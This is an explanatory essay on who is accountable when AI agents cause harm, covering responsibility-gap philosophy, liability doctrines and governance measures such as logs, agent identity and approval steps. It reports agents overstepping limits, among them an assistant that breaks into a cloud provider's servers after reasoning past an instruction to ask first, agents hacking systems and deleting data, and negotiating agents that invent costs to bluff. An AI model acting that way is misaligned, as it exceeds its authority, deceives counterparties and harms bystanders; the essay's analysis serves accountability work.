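The participants kept some control. One let her companion order takeaways but had it ask before paying. Another restricted hers to reading files after it changed some on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. A third normally let her companion write what it liked, but stepped in when it revealed her occupation in a public forum.

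All ten were women aged 19 to 37 whom the researchers found on one social media platform, and nobody independently checked what they said about their systems. People who love their companions are probably more likely than a shop owner looking at a refund bill to see a choice as the agent's own. The study can't establish how common this is among other users, but it does show that a person can know exactly which parts she configured and still regard the outcome as somebody else's decision.

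Feng and colleagues think this spreads responsibility in an unusual way, because believing that the agent chose is part of what makes the relationship meaningful. Companies have a more practical reason to describe their agents as making choices.

### "Rogue" agents and the man with the hammer

Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as an obstacle to accountability, separate from the problem of many hands. People are tempted to blame the computer because it is part of the cause, and once they have done so they often stop looking for other causes. Talk of agents that "decide", "refuse" and "go rogue" adds to the temptation. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) warns that giving AI systems even limited legal personhood would encourage "responsibility laundering", in which people say that the agent did it and they didn't.

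It is hard to write about agents without using words that normally describe people. Shapira and colleagues use names and pronouns for their agents and write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, but explain that they mean only what it visibly did. This shorthand is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when a company reports what the agent decided during an incident and leaves out who gave it the password.

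Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI tools at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He was asked what the law could do after OpenAI told Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government health portal. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". He described a joke about a man who tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified to learn that it has, and concluded, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

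In *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, CNA understood "developers" to mean those who instruct the agents. The chair also suggested that the FTC could use its existing power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

The hammer comparison works best when an AI company runs its own agent, because the company trained the model, set the task and built the enclosure that was supposed to contain it. No one else was using the tool. Ferguson was also right to point to the records, but in the remarks the two outlets quote, he doesn't identify the incidents in which the records showed agents following instructions.

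His description doesn't fit every case. Nobody had told PocketOS's agent to delete anything. The agent that deleted its owner's mail server was following a request, but from someone who had no right to make it. "It did what it was told" can therefore be true without identifying who gave the instructions, and a general instruction such as "fix the problem" may leave it unclear whether anyone asked for the particular act. A hammer also doesn't choose what to hit, whereas the people who supply and use an agent have decided to leave that choice to a model. They can be asked why they did so, but that decision is different from deciding to swing a hammer.

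Calling the agent a tool doesn't establish who was using it either. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity called the shopping assistant a tool and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. Ferguson used the same idea to point to developers. Two years earlier, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*, he had dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued then that the FTC shouldn't penalise a developer just because other people could use its product to deceive. Brinsa finds the two positions consistent, because in both Ferguson looked at who directed the tool and what they knew. If Brinsa is right, a company that sells an agent to the shop may have less to fear from Ferguson's remarks than the headlines suggested.

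Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees that agents don't act independently of their creators, but he told a Senate hearing that the problem of intent under existing hacking laws remains. Ferguson's remarks don't change those laws, and Brinsa points out that no rule or court decision supports those remarks.

The FTC has also opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to Zweifel-Keegan. If its investigators get the full logs, they can check whether the agents were instructed to do what they did. They will find it harder to reconstruct decisions that leave little trace in a log, including why somebody thought the enclosure was secure enough to start the test.

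## Does every harm trace back to somebody's decision?

FTC investigators may get every log, setting and email they ask for and still find that nobody chose the harm and everyone involved was reasonably careful. If the people who configure a system are accountable for what it does, they must be accountable in these cases too, not only when somebody typed a wrong number.

### The argument in four premises

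Written out in full, the claim is an argument:

1. People choose to put the system to work.
2. They set its bounds, such as its tools, permissions and limits.
3. They can foresee the kind of harm it might do, even if they can't foresee the particular act.
4. Anyone who does all of this is accountable for the harm.

Therefore, the people who configure a system are accountable for the harm it does.

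Premises 1 to 3 are factual, so they may be true of one system and false of another. Premise 4 is a principle, and how plausible it is depends on what "accountable" means. Having to explain what happened is a much lighter burden than deserving blame, and it can fall on somebody who did nothing wrong.

The word "they" can also refer to more than one party. The shop's owner chose to use the refund agent, its supplier set many of the bounds, and the model's developer probably knew most about how the model could fail. If each premise is true of a different party, the conclusion doesn't follow for any of them. The argument works better when we apply it to one party at a time, and only to the part of the system that party controlled.

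### The lift that learned

Andreas Matthias (2004) disputed premises 2 and 3 in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that it is unjust to hold people responsible for something unless they had enough control over it, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. This works even when the manual is just common knowledge. Someone who burns down his house through normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

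Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. He imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to passenger traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. There may also be no faulty code to find, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

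Matthias called such cases the responsibility gap. Society could avoid the gap by refusing to use learning machines, but he considered this unrealistic because tasks like traffic control are too complicated for simpler programs.

The shop's refund agent only partly fits his description. The owner could have read the note it saved about full refunds and deleted it, whereas nobody can read what the lift's neural network has learned. But she couldn't have known beforehand how the model would respond to a broken-down van, and in that respect she was much like the lift's manufacturer.

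In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but several of his critics consider it the main one.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

Himmelreich (2019) discusses weapons that select their own targets. The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that when such a weapon kills civilians, the commander had no control over whether it did harm. Himmelreich disagrees, because the commander could have decided not to use it. He limits this claim to commanders who had a real choice, and he sets aside what they knew. His reply therefore defends premise 2, about control, but not premise 3, about foresight.

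Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017), in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, argue that our everyday ideas about responsibility are adequate for these machines. We already blame people for taking unreasonable risks. If a reasonable risk still leads to harm, we usually call it an accident.

This works well in the shop's case. The owner connected an agent to her payment account and left it alone for a weekend without a spending cap. We can blame her for that even though she didn't choose to make the 40 refunds.

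It does change what we blame her for, though. Another owner might set up the same agent just as carelessly and have no late parcels that weekend. Both owners took the same risk, so on this view they deserve the same blame, although only one lost $5,000. Some people will find that too lenient on the unlucky owner, or too harsh on the lucky one.

Premise 1, that people choose to deploy an agent, may also be false for the person who works most closely with it. An assistant whose employer tells her to use the agent has little choice.

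### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of at least four problems, which can arise separately:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame, because everyone who contributed to the harm has a legitimate excuse. This is Matthias's gap.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own actions to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
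- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because the people who really made the decision work for a private contractor.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

Systems that don't learn can cause these problems too. Robodebt followed a simple formula, but the royal commission's public report still omitted the names of the people referred for prosecution.

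Better explanations wouldn't close every gap either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that experts may be able to explain a complex system's behaviour only afterwards. If engineers spent a month finding out why the lift ignored the 34th floor, the executive would get his explanation, but it wouldn't show that anyone could have predicted the delay.

Daniel Tigard draws a more optimistic conclusion from the different forms of responsibility. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that when one form has no suitable target, another can often take its place. Even if nobody deserves blame for the lift, the tenants can demand an explanation from the building's owner and insist on a repair. That seems right as long as the owner has some reason to listen to them.

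*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Roughly, the first means that people don't know who is responsible, and the second means that control isn't where it should be. The PocketOS case has some of each. Outsiders don't know whether Cursor's approval step failed or somebody switched it off, though they could find out from a good log. PocketOS also had no power to delay a deletion on Railway's servers, and a log wouldn't have changed that.

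Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace some of the disagreement to an older dispute, not specific to machines, about how much feelings such as resentment and gratitude, called "reactive attitudes", matter to responsibility. People who think blame is mainly fitting resentment will worry when there is nobody it would be fitting to resent, while those who think blame is meant to improve behaviour will look for whoever can fix the lift.

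### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher, a law lecturer at the University of Galway, questions whether we should want somebody to be responsible for every harm. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and asking a colleague to choose only passes the burden to them. If a machine chose, perhaps nobody would have to bear it.

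This objection is to the spirit of premise 4, and it is most persuasive when the options are about equally bad and the doctor's guilt does no good. But somebody still has to decide how the machine compares patients. If it always favours the younger one, the older patient's family will reasonably want to know who thought that was fair.

Relief from guilt can also be harmful. In the die-rolling experiments, many of the people who reported their own rolls probably stayed honest because they felt responsible.

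### A class that opens at midnight

IMDA's working group applied the law to an invented case that tests every premise. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y. She gives it access to a document, stored with cloud company Z, that contains her phone number and credit card details. Whenever she assigns a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. Y's terms warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and they make users responsible for whatever it does.

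Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't get her details. It breaks into Z's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

According to the agent's written reasoning, this was a high-impact action and it would normally have consulted Alice. But she was asleep, and the class might soon be full.

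Z and its customers want compensation.

### If they have to prove carelessness

To succeed in negligence, Z and its customers would have to identify someone who owed them a duty of care and fell short. IMDA's group went through the candidates:

- **The model's developer** could have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts. It could also have told other companies how reliably the model asks for confirmation.
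- **The maker of the browser tool** has a good defence, because its tool clicked where the model directed it to. It might be at fault if it should have blocked a website that was already known to be harmful.
- **Company Y** could have tested how the agent behaves when following instructions becomes difficult, and added safeguards if the results were bad.
- **Alice** told the agent to ask first. She could also have watched it work, but an assistant that needs watching at midnight isn't much of an assistant. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user".
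- **Z** followed the industry's security standards. The group wondered whether companies whose systems agents use will also have to protect themselves against agents in particular.

Alice's request that the agent ask first was an instructed limit. In its written reasoning, the agent mentioned her instruction and then gave a reason for ignoring it, which suggests that better wording might not have helped. Y could have enforced a limit instead, for instance by making its software pause whenever a website refused access, and a court might reasonably ask why it hadn't.

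Even if Y was careless, it could argue that the loss was too remote. A company that sells an assistant for everyday tasks might expect wrong bookings and wasted money, but a break-in goes far beyond booking a class.

A negligence rule has the advantage that careful companies don't pay for harm they couldn't reasonably have prevented. But the victims then bear the losses, even if they had no say in what happened. Z's customers, for example, would have to cover their own losses from the identity theft if their claim failed.

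### If somebody has to pay regardless

Under strict liability, the claimants would not have to prove carelessness. The law might let them claim from any one company in a defined group, such as the developer and Y, and leave those companies to divide the cost. Somebody would first have to decide which companies belong in the group.

IMDA's group considered an English precedent for this, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under its rule, a landowner who brings something unnatural and potentially damaging onto their land can be liable if it escapes, however careful they were. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled an escape, but others were reluctant to call agents dangerous. The comparison seems to fit an agent that can browse the internet freely with someone's credit card better than one that can only look up class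 times.

However, a reservoir can flood only a limited area, while one booking could expose thousands of people's documents. Y might withdraw a cheap assistant rather than accept that risk. The group discussed limiting strict liability to consumer products, or to losses within one or two "hops" of the agent. Under a one-hop limit, Z might get its money back while the customers whose documents it stored got nothing, even though they were the least able to protect themselves.

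Strict liability still gives a company a reason to test properly, because a company that has to pay for every accident saves money by having fewer of them. The chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, concludes in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* that this incentive disappears because strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. But the company loses only the chance to avoid paying by proving that it was careful. The concern is stronger for Alice, who wouldn't be paying.

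### When everyone was careful

In the hardest version of the case, the developer, Y, Alice and Z all did everything anyone could reasonably expect of them, and the agent still broke in. The claimants would probably lose a negligence claim. IMDA's group didn't settle who should bear the loss, but it suggested considering how clear the warnings were, whether the companies that profit from the agent carry a matching share of the risk, and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent.

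One option is to treat the break-in as an accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise a similar view from the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller think society can accept such blameless failures from AI too, if engineers make them as rare as technically feasible and keep the risk to each person low.

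Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets engineers set the standard by which everyone else judges engineers. They compare it with medicine, where courts used to rely heavily on doctors to say whether another doctor had been negligent, but have been moving away from doing so.

The space agency lost its own Mars vehicle on a mission it had chosen, but Z's customers had nothing to gain from Alice's class. Calling the break-in an accident may be fair to Y's engineers, but it doesn't explain why strangers should bear the harm.

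The hardest version, in which nobody could have predicted the harm, may also become rarer. The column in The Business Times says nobody could have predicted the hack. IMDA's group met between March and May 2026, before Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real companies. Those break-ins happened during hacking tests, so they don't show that a personal assistant would do the same to book a class. But PocketOS's agent was doing routine work when it used a key nobody had meant to give it. Under a foreseeability test like the UKJT's, a company in Y's position would now find it harder to say it had never imagined an agent getting round an obstacle this way.

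### The phantom agent

Some laws require intent, and nobody intended the break-in at Z. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that this is less of an obstacle than it looks, because courts have always inferred intent from external evidence. In an American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to the buyer. Companies have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes based on what their people knew and decided.

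Gervais and Nay call AI systems phantoms because their acts affect people's legal rights although the law doesn't recognise them as anyone. They propose treating an AI system's conduct as intentional where a particular legal rule needs it to be, and attributing it to the people or companies behind the system. A court would consider five factors:

- how far the system acted on its own initiative
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles
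- whether its designers built it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether the setting was risky, as in healthcare or a product for children

Alice's agent would score highly on initiative and persistence. The answer could still differ between a claim for compensation and a criminal trial, which Gervais and Nay see as an advantage. According to Mondaq's summary, the factors aren't part of any recognised legal test.

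Gervais and Nay also report two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent faced a series of obstacles and never drifted from its goal, even when it had to give up. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and costs to get better terms, although nobody had told them to bluff. These results support premise 3, since a company that knows agents behave like this can't easily claim to be surprised when they do. The evidence is fairly weak, because Anthropic's Claude Code designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering.

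In criminal law, Gervais and Nay would focus on recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The reckless act would be releasing the agent without adequate safeguards, so prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone wanted the particular harm. A company that avoided testing its agent so it wouldn't learn about the risk might still be criminally liable, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

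The proposal is less clear about which person should be accountable. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party shaped, and rely on the principle that whoever delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. On a simple reading, that makes Alice responsible. They justify the principle by saying that the person who delegates usually understands the system better than the outsiders it deals with. That is true of most companies but not of Alice, so Y looks like the better candidate, although Y's terms state the opposite.

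### Should an AI be a legal person?

Another way to fill the gap is to make the agent itself answerable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports that supporters of a limited legal status think it could make liability easier to attribute in high-risk or highly autonomous uses. Brensing (2026) presents legal personality as part of a move from controlling AI to structured cooperation with it, and describes a pilot under development that would use limited companies in the EU.

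A company is already a legal person without a mind, so it isn't absurd to make an AI agent a legal person too. Z could then sue Alice's agent directly instead of investigating everybody else. If the law required the agent to have insurance, Z might also be compensated.

But the insurance would provide most of the benefit, and the law could simply require Y to buy it. Without insurance or money of its own, the agent couldn't pay damages. Gervais and Nay argue that nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system, and that the cost of its mistakes ends up with its developer or deployer anyway. They also worry that personhood would help those companies avoid blame. For example, Y might give each agent a legal identity and $1,000, and tell Z to sue the agent.

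Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intent to an AI system applies to one legal question at a time, gives the system no rights, and leaves a human or a company responsible. They offer this as an answer to critics who could say that such attribution makes the system a person in all but name. They compare it to the law on dangerous animals, which makes keepers liable without deciding what the animals intended. Much of the disagreement disappears if legal personality is just a bundle of rules, as the legal scholars Buocz and Eisenberger maintain. The useful question would then be who has to pay, explain and repair, whatever the law calls the agent.

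Neither attribution nor legal personality helps much when the people behind an agent can't be found. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a legal article that compares three situations: one firm builds and deploys the agent, two known firms do, or nobody can identify either the developer or the deployer. The article tests five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, and concludes that all of them fail in the third situation because nobody can be held responsible. Premise 1 may still be true, since somebody presumably chose to start the agent, but the victim can't use that fact. Making the agent a legal person would let the victim name it in a lawsuit, but wouldn't help much beyond that.

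### Who pays and who is to blame

A compensation fund, one of the options Gervais and Nay suggest, could pay that victim without identifying anyone responsible. Strict liability would make Y compensate Z's customers. Neither would require anyone to establish whether a person had done wrong.

That helps someone who has lost her savings, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating it as a complete answer. We can know who pays without knowing who is responsible or how to prevent the next break-in. Rich companies may treat compensation as an ordinary expense. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias himself now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

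Someone can also be to blame when there is no loss to compensate. Suppose another company releases an assistant without testing it, and by luck the assistant never harms anyone. That company was more careless than Y in the hardest version of the case, but under strict liability only Y would have to pay, because nobody has a loss to claim from the other company.

In Bovens's terms, compensation is a consequence, but accountability also requires an explanation to someone who can question it. Y could pay Z's customers, admit nothing and leave the agent as it was. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that the people involved with such systems take on responsibility together, which it calls "shared responsibilization". Y could do this by naming a manager in advance to answer for the agent's mistakes. She might not be to blame for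 the break-in, but Z's customers could ask her why a locked door hadn't made the agent stop, and she could have the agent changed.

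## How can the responsible decisions be kept visible?

If company Y appoints a manager to answer for its agent's mistakes, she will need to know who set the agent up, what they allowed it to do and when they last changed it. Companies already keep similar records about their staff and software. Keeping them for an agent takes more work, because several companies control the settings and some settings change while the agent runs.

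### Singapore's framework for agents

The Singapore regulator IMDA publishes practical guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) came out on 20 May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. It is advice rather than law, and has four parts:

1. Assess and limit the risks beforehand, by choosing suitable tasks and giving the agent only the tools and data it needs.
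2. Make humans meaningfully accountable.
3. Use technical controls, test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it.
4. Help users to act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and training employees who work with it.

Under the second part, the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA asks organisations to divide the work in advance: leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams set basic protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. Contracts should settle what outside suppliers must do. If a supplier can't provide a log of the agent's actions, IMDA suggests finding another product or giving the agent less to do. It also asks for human oversight that stays effective after people have got used to the agent.

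The framework includes case studies, most of them apparently companies' own accounts. Some report savings. For example, Dayos, which automates office software, says that replacing its IT helpdesk system with an agent cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. None reports how often an agent made mistakes with and without the recommended controls. The case studies are therefore good evidence that companies can apply these measures, but they don't show how much harm the measures prevent.

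### An owner who can change the agent

The simplest measure is to name one person who is accountable for the agent and can change its settings or switch it off. Staff and customers then know whom to ask.

PwC Singapore took a similar approach with a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for using it responsibly, while a separate technical team maintains it and handles changes to the model. This division of work is reasonable, but the owner may depend on colleagues to change the system she is accountable for. A good test of her power is whether she could stop the agent immediately without asking anyone. If she couldn't, she may end up like the bank staff who had to explain loan decisions they could not change.

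IMDA recommends linking each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". This could be stricter, since only the human user is a person a customer could question. A department's head can answer for it, but a supervising agent needs an owner too.

Naming an owner also fails when the owner leaves and nobody replaces them, or when they have 200 agents and can't monitor any of them properly. A central list of agents, which IMDA recommends, would reveal both problems if somebody kept it up to date.

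### A dated record of changes

A change record shows who changed which setting, when, and what the setting was before. It lets an investigator reconstruct the configuration in place when the agent acted, which may differ from the one she finds a month later.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes need a review. Its examples include a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business and a drop in performance. Small changes such as "prompt refinements" can get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one.

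This makes sense for most changes, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. The shop's owner gave her agent a three-word instruction, "keep customers happy", and it paid out $5,000. A reviewer would do better to ask what the agent might now do that it couldn't or wouldn't do before.

A record of changes made by staff will also miss changes that nobody at the company made, such as a new model from the supplier or a note that the agent saves. The record should also cover the documents the agent uses. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, found that its agent for filling in security questionnaires sometimes relied on expired documents, so it added version numbers and expiry dates so that the system would select current ones. If the shop revises its refund policy, its record should show which version the agent had on any given day.

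### Logs that show what allowed an action

A log entry such as "Saturday, 10.14 a.m., refund, $125" shows what happened but not why it was possible. A more useful entry would add the customer's message, the instructions in force, the account that made the payment and the permission that allowed it.

With those details, an investigator can separate what people asked for from what they merely made possible. At PocketOS, such an entry would have listed the routine job, the web-address token and the deletion together, making the mismatch obvious, but only after the deletion.

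A log can prove that the model received an instruction, but not that the instruction caused the action. The model's written reasoning can't prove that either, but it can help people decide what to fix. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given, so the testers knew which instruction to add.

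Agents also produce more log entries than anyone can read. IMDA suggests automatic alerts, such as when an agent calls the same tool too many times in a short period. It also says that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. This would prevent a manager from erasing the evidence, but the shop's customers benefit only if somebody outside the shop can demand to see it.

### An identity of its own

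If an agent uses an employee's login, the log records the agent's actions under the employee's name. This is why the assistant manager, who was on holiday, appeared to have opened a customer's payment details.

IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and recording whether it is acting independently or for a particular person. The log could then show that the shop's order assistant opened the payment details on behalf of a temporary worker. IMDA also recommends that permissions be narrow, expire, and not pass from one agent to another.

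A separate identity wouldn't necessarily have stopped the temporary worker from seeing the bank account number. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The assistant manager had access to payment details, so she could have given an agent that access without breaking the rule. The software also needs to check the permissions of whoever is asking. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested this in a property company's system by logging in with restricted accounts and asking increasingly indirect questions about other departments' figures.

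Existing identity systems aren't well suited to agents. According to IMDA, they are typically designed for one individual with a fixed set of permissions, so they work poorly when an agent serves several people or starts other agents to help it.

Identifying an agent is even harder for an outsider. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents in their index published stable identifiers that a website could use to recognise them. Six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent added a digital signature to its requests, which a website can check against a public key to confirm that they came from ChatGPT Agent.

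If the shop's agent had signed its requests, the owner of the parcel-tracking website it crashed could have found out which company's product sent them, instead of starting with a list of anonymous visitors. But the signatures wouldn't have shown her which of that company's customers was using the agent, or what the customer had asked it to do.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would require some AI agents to identify themselves. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. According to the Senate's official record (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), he introduced it on 21 July and it went to the commerce committee.

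The bill would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them online. As DLA Piper (2026) explains in a guide to the proposal, platforms with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States would have to give these agents access. In return, the companies that provide the agents would take on duties to their users and to the authorities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists several that bear on accountability:

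- Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules.
- Agents would have to maintain auditable records in real time.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions. The standards would also cover how users grant limited authority to an agent and take it back.

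Under the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act*, agents would also have to make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation, according to a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office.

CyberScoop says people could use the planned list of providers to establish human ownership of agents. But an investigator would still need the provider's records to find out who gave the agent its task. It's also unclear how thoroughly registrations would be checked. Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that, under the June draft, the FTC could base the terms on self-attestation, in which companies vouch for themselves. The bill also provides for independent certification.

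Under the bill, agents enter a platform through a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, which is roughly how Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon. The bill also doesn't settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorised.

Warner wrote that "AI agents must be accountable to the people they serve". The owner of the tracking website isn't one of those people, and her site is far too small to count as a covered platform.

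### Approval for the actions that matter

IMDA recommends reserving approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, because reviewers who get too many requests stop reading them. It also recommends letting users add their own conditions, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

Dayos sorted its IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step:

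| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the employee who made it confirms the proposed solution |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

This lets the engineers focus on fewer decisions and shows who approved each repair. Dayos considers the first group fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of it. But some access requests may not be fully reversible. If the agent gives the wrong person access to salary records, Dayos can withdraw the access, but she will still know what she read. She also confirms that the agent has solved her problem.

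Approvals are more informative when the reviewer understands the request. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. It can also ask again if a command the user has already allowed later appears in a suspicious form. Without that second check, the log might record that the user approved a dangerous command when they had approved only a harmless one.

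IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by measuring how long they take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. These figures are hard to interpret, because a shop assistant who approves 99% of refunds may not be reading them, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. The shop could learn more by adding a few obviously wrong refunds to her queue.

IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action by default when the supervisor can't be reached. This rule would have stopped Alice's agent at midnight if the software had recognised that the break-in needed approval, but she might have lost her place in the class. At the shop, 40 customers would have had to wait until Monday. Companies buy agents partly to avoid such delays, so they will be tempted to turn the rule off.

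### A payroll agent with a ceiling

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes in IMDA's framework how it combines several of these measures for its payroll agent. Each month, the agent calculates salaries and government contributions, checks expense claims and account details, and then pays everyone.

Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that applies only to that month. It specifies:

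- which employees' records the agent can use
- the rates for government contributions
- which expenses count, and up to what amount
- the most that the agent can transfer in total, which is the base salaries plus a margin

The company keeps salaries and bank details in a protected part of the hardware, where the sensitive calculations run. The agent sees only employee reference codes and general reasons for each flag, so a malicious message can't trick it into revealing a bank account number.

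The same hardware checks every action against the director's credential and blocks anything outside the limits. The system records each step, including blocked ones, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

Someone investigating an overpayment would therefore know who had authorised that month's run and within what limits. The director has to issue a new permission every month, so an old one couldn't stay in force unnoticed for years. This is much better than having the agent use her password.

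The arrangement still has weaknesses. A ceiling on the total won't catch a mistake that leaves the total below it, such as paying one employee's bonus to another. The director may also start reissuing last month's credential without reading it. The log would then correctly name her as the person who decided, but that wouldn't be very informative. Terminal 3 sells technology for processing private data, so it has an interest in describing the system favourably, and its account doesn't include the number of wrong payments the checks have stopped.

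### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Four of its articles are particularly relevant:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
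- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to keep them too, and to make sure that the people overseeing the system have the necessary training, authority and support.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. A shop whose supplier stores everything may therefore have few logs of its own. Six months is also short compared with the nine years that Knight Capital's old code stayed on its servers.

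A log could meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act without identifying who made any decision. The article requires logs to identify the people who verified a result when a system does remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database, but it doesn't require this for a recruitment agent.

These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the rules wouldn't oblige the shop to keep a log of the agent's refunds even once they apply.

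### What outsiders can find out

Customers should at least know when they are dealing with an AI agent. IMDA recommends telling them in the conversation rather than in separate documentation, explaining what the agent can do, and giving them a human contact. Workday, which makes HR software, also tells users what its recruitment agent can't do, such as decide whom to hire.

Disclosure works badly if it mainly shifts the work of checking to the user. IMDA gives double-checking all the information the agent provides as an example of a user's responsibility, but Air Canada lost its case partly because it couldn't explain why a customer should have to do that. Disclosure within a conversation also doesn't reach people outside it, such as the customers whose documents Alice's agent exposed.

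Many developers publish little about their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about 30 agents up to the end of 2025. For 21, they found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Platforms that businesses use to build agents generally leave this disclosure to the business.

Users often get more information than outsiders do. Ten of the agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act on their own had no documented way to stop them.

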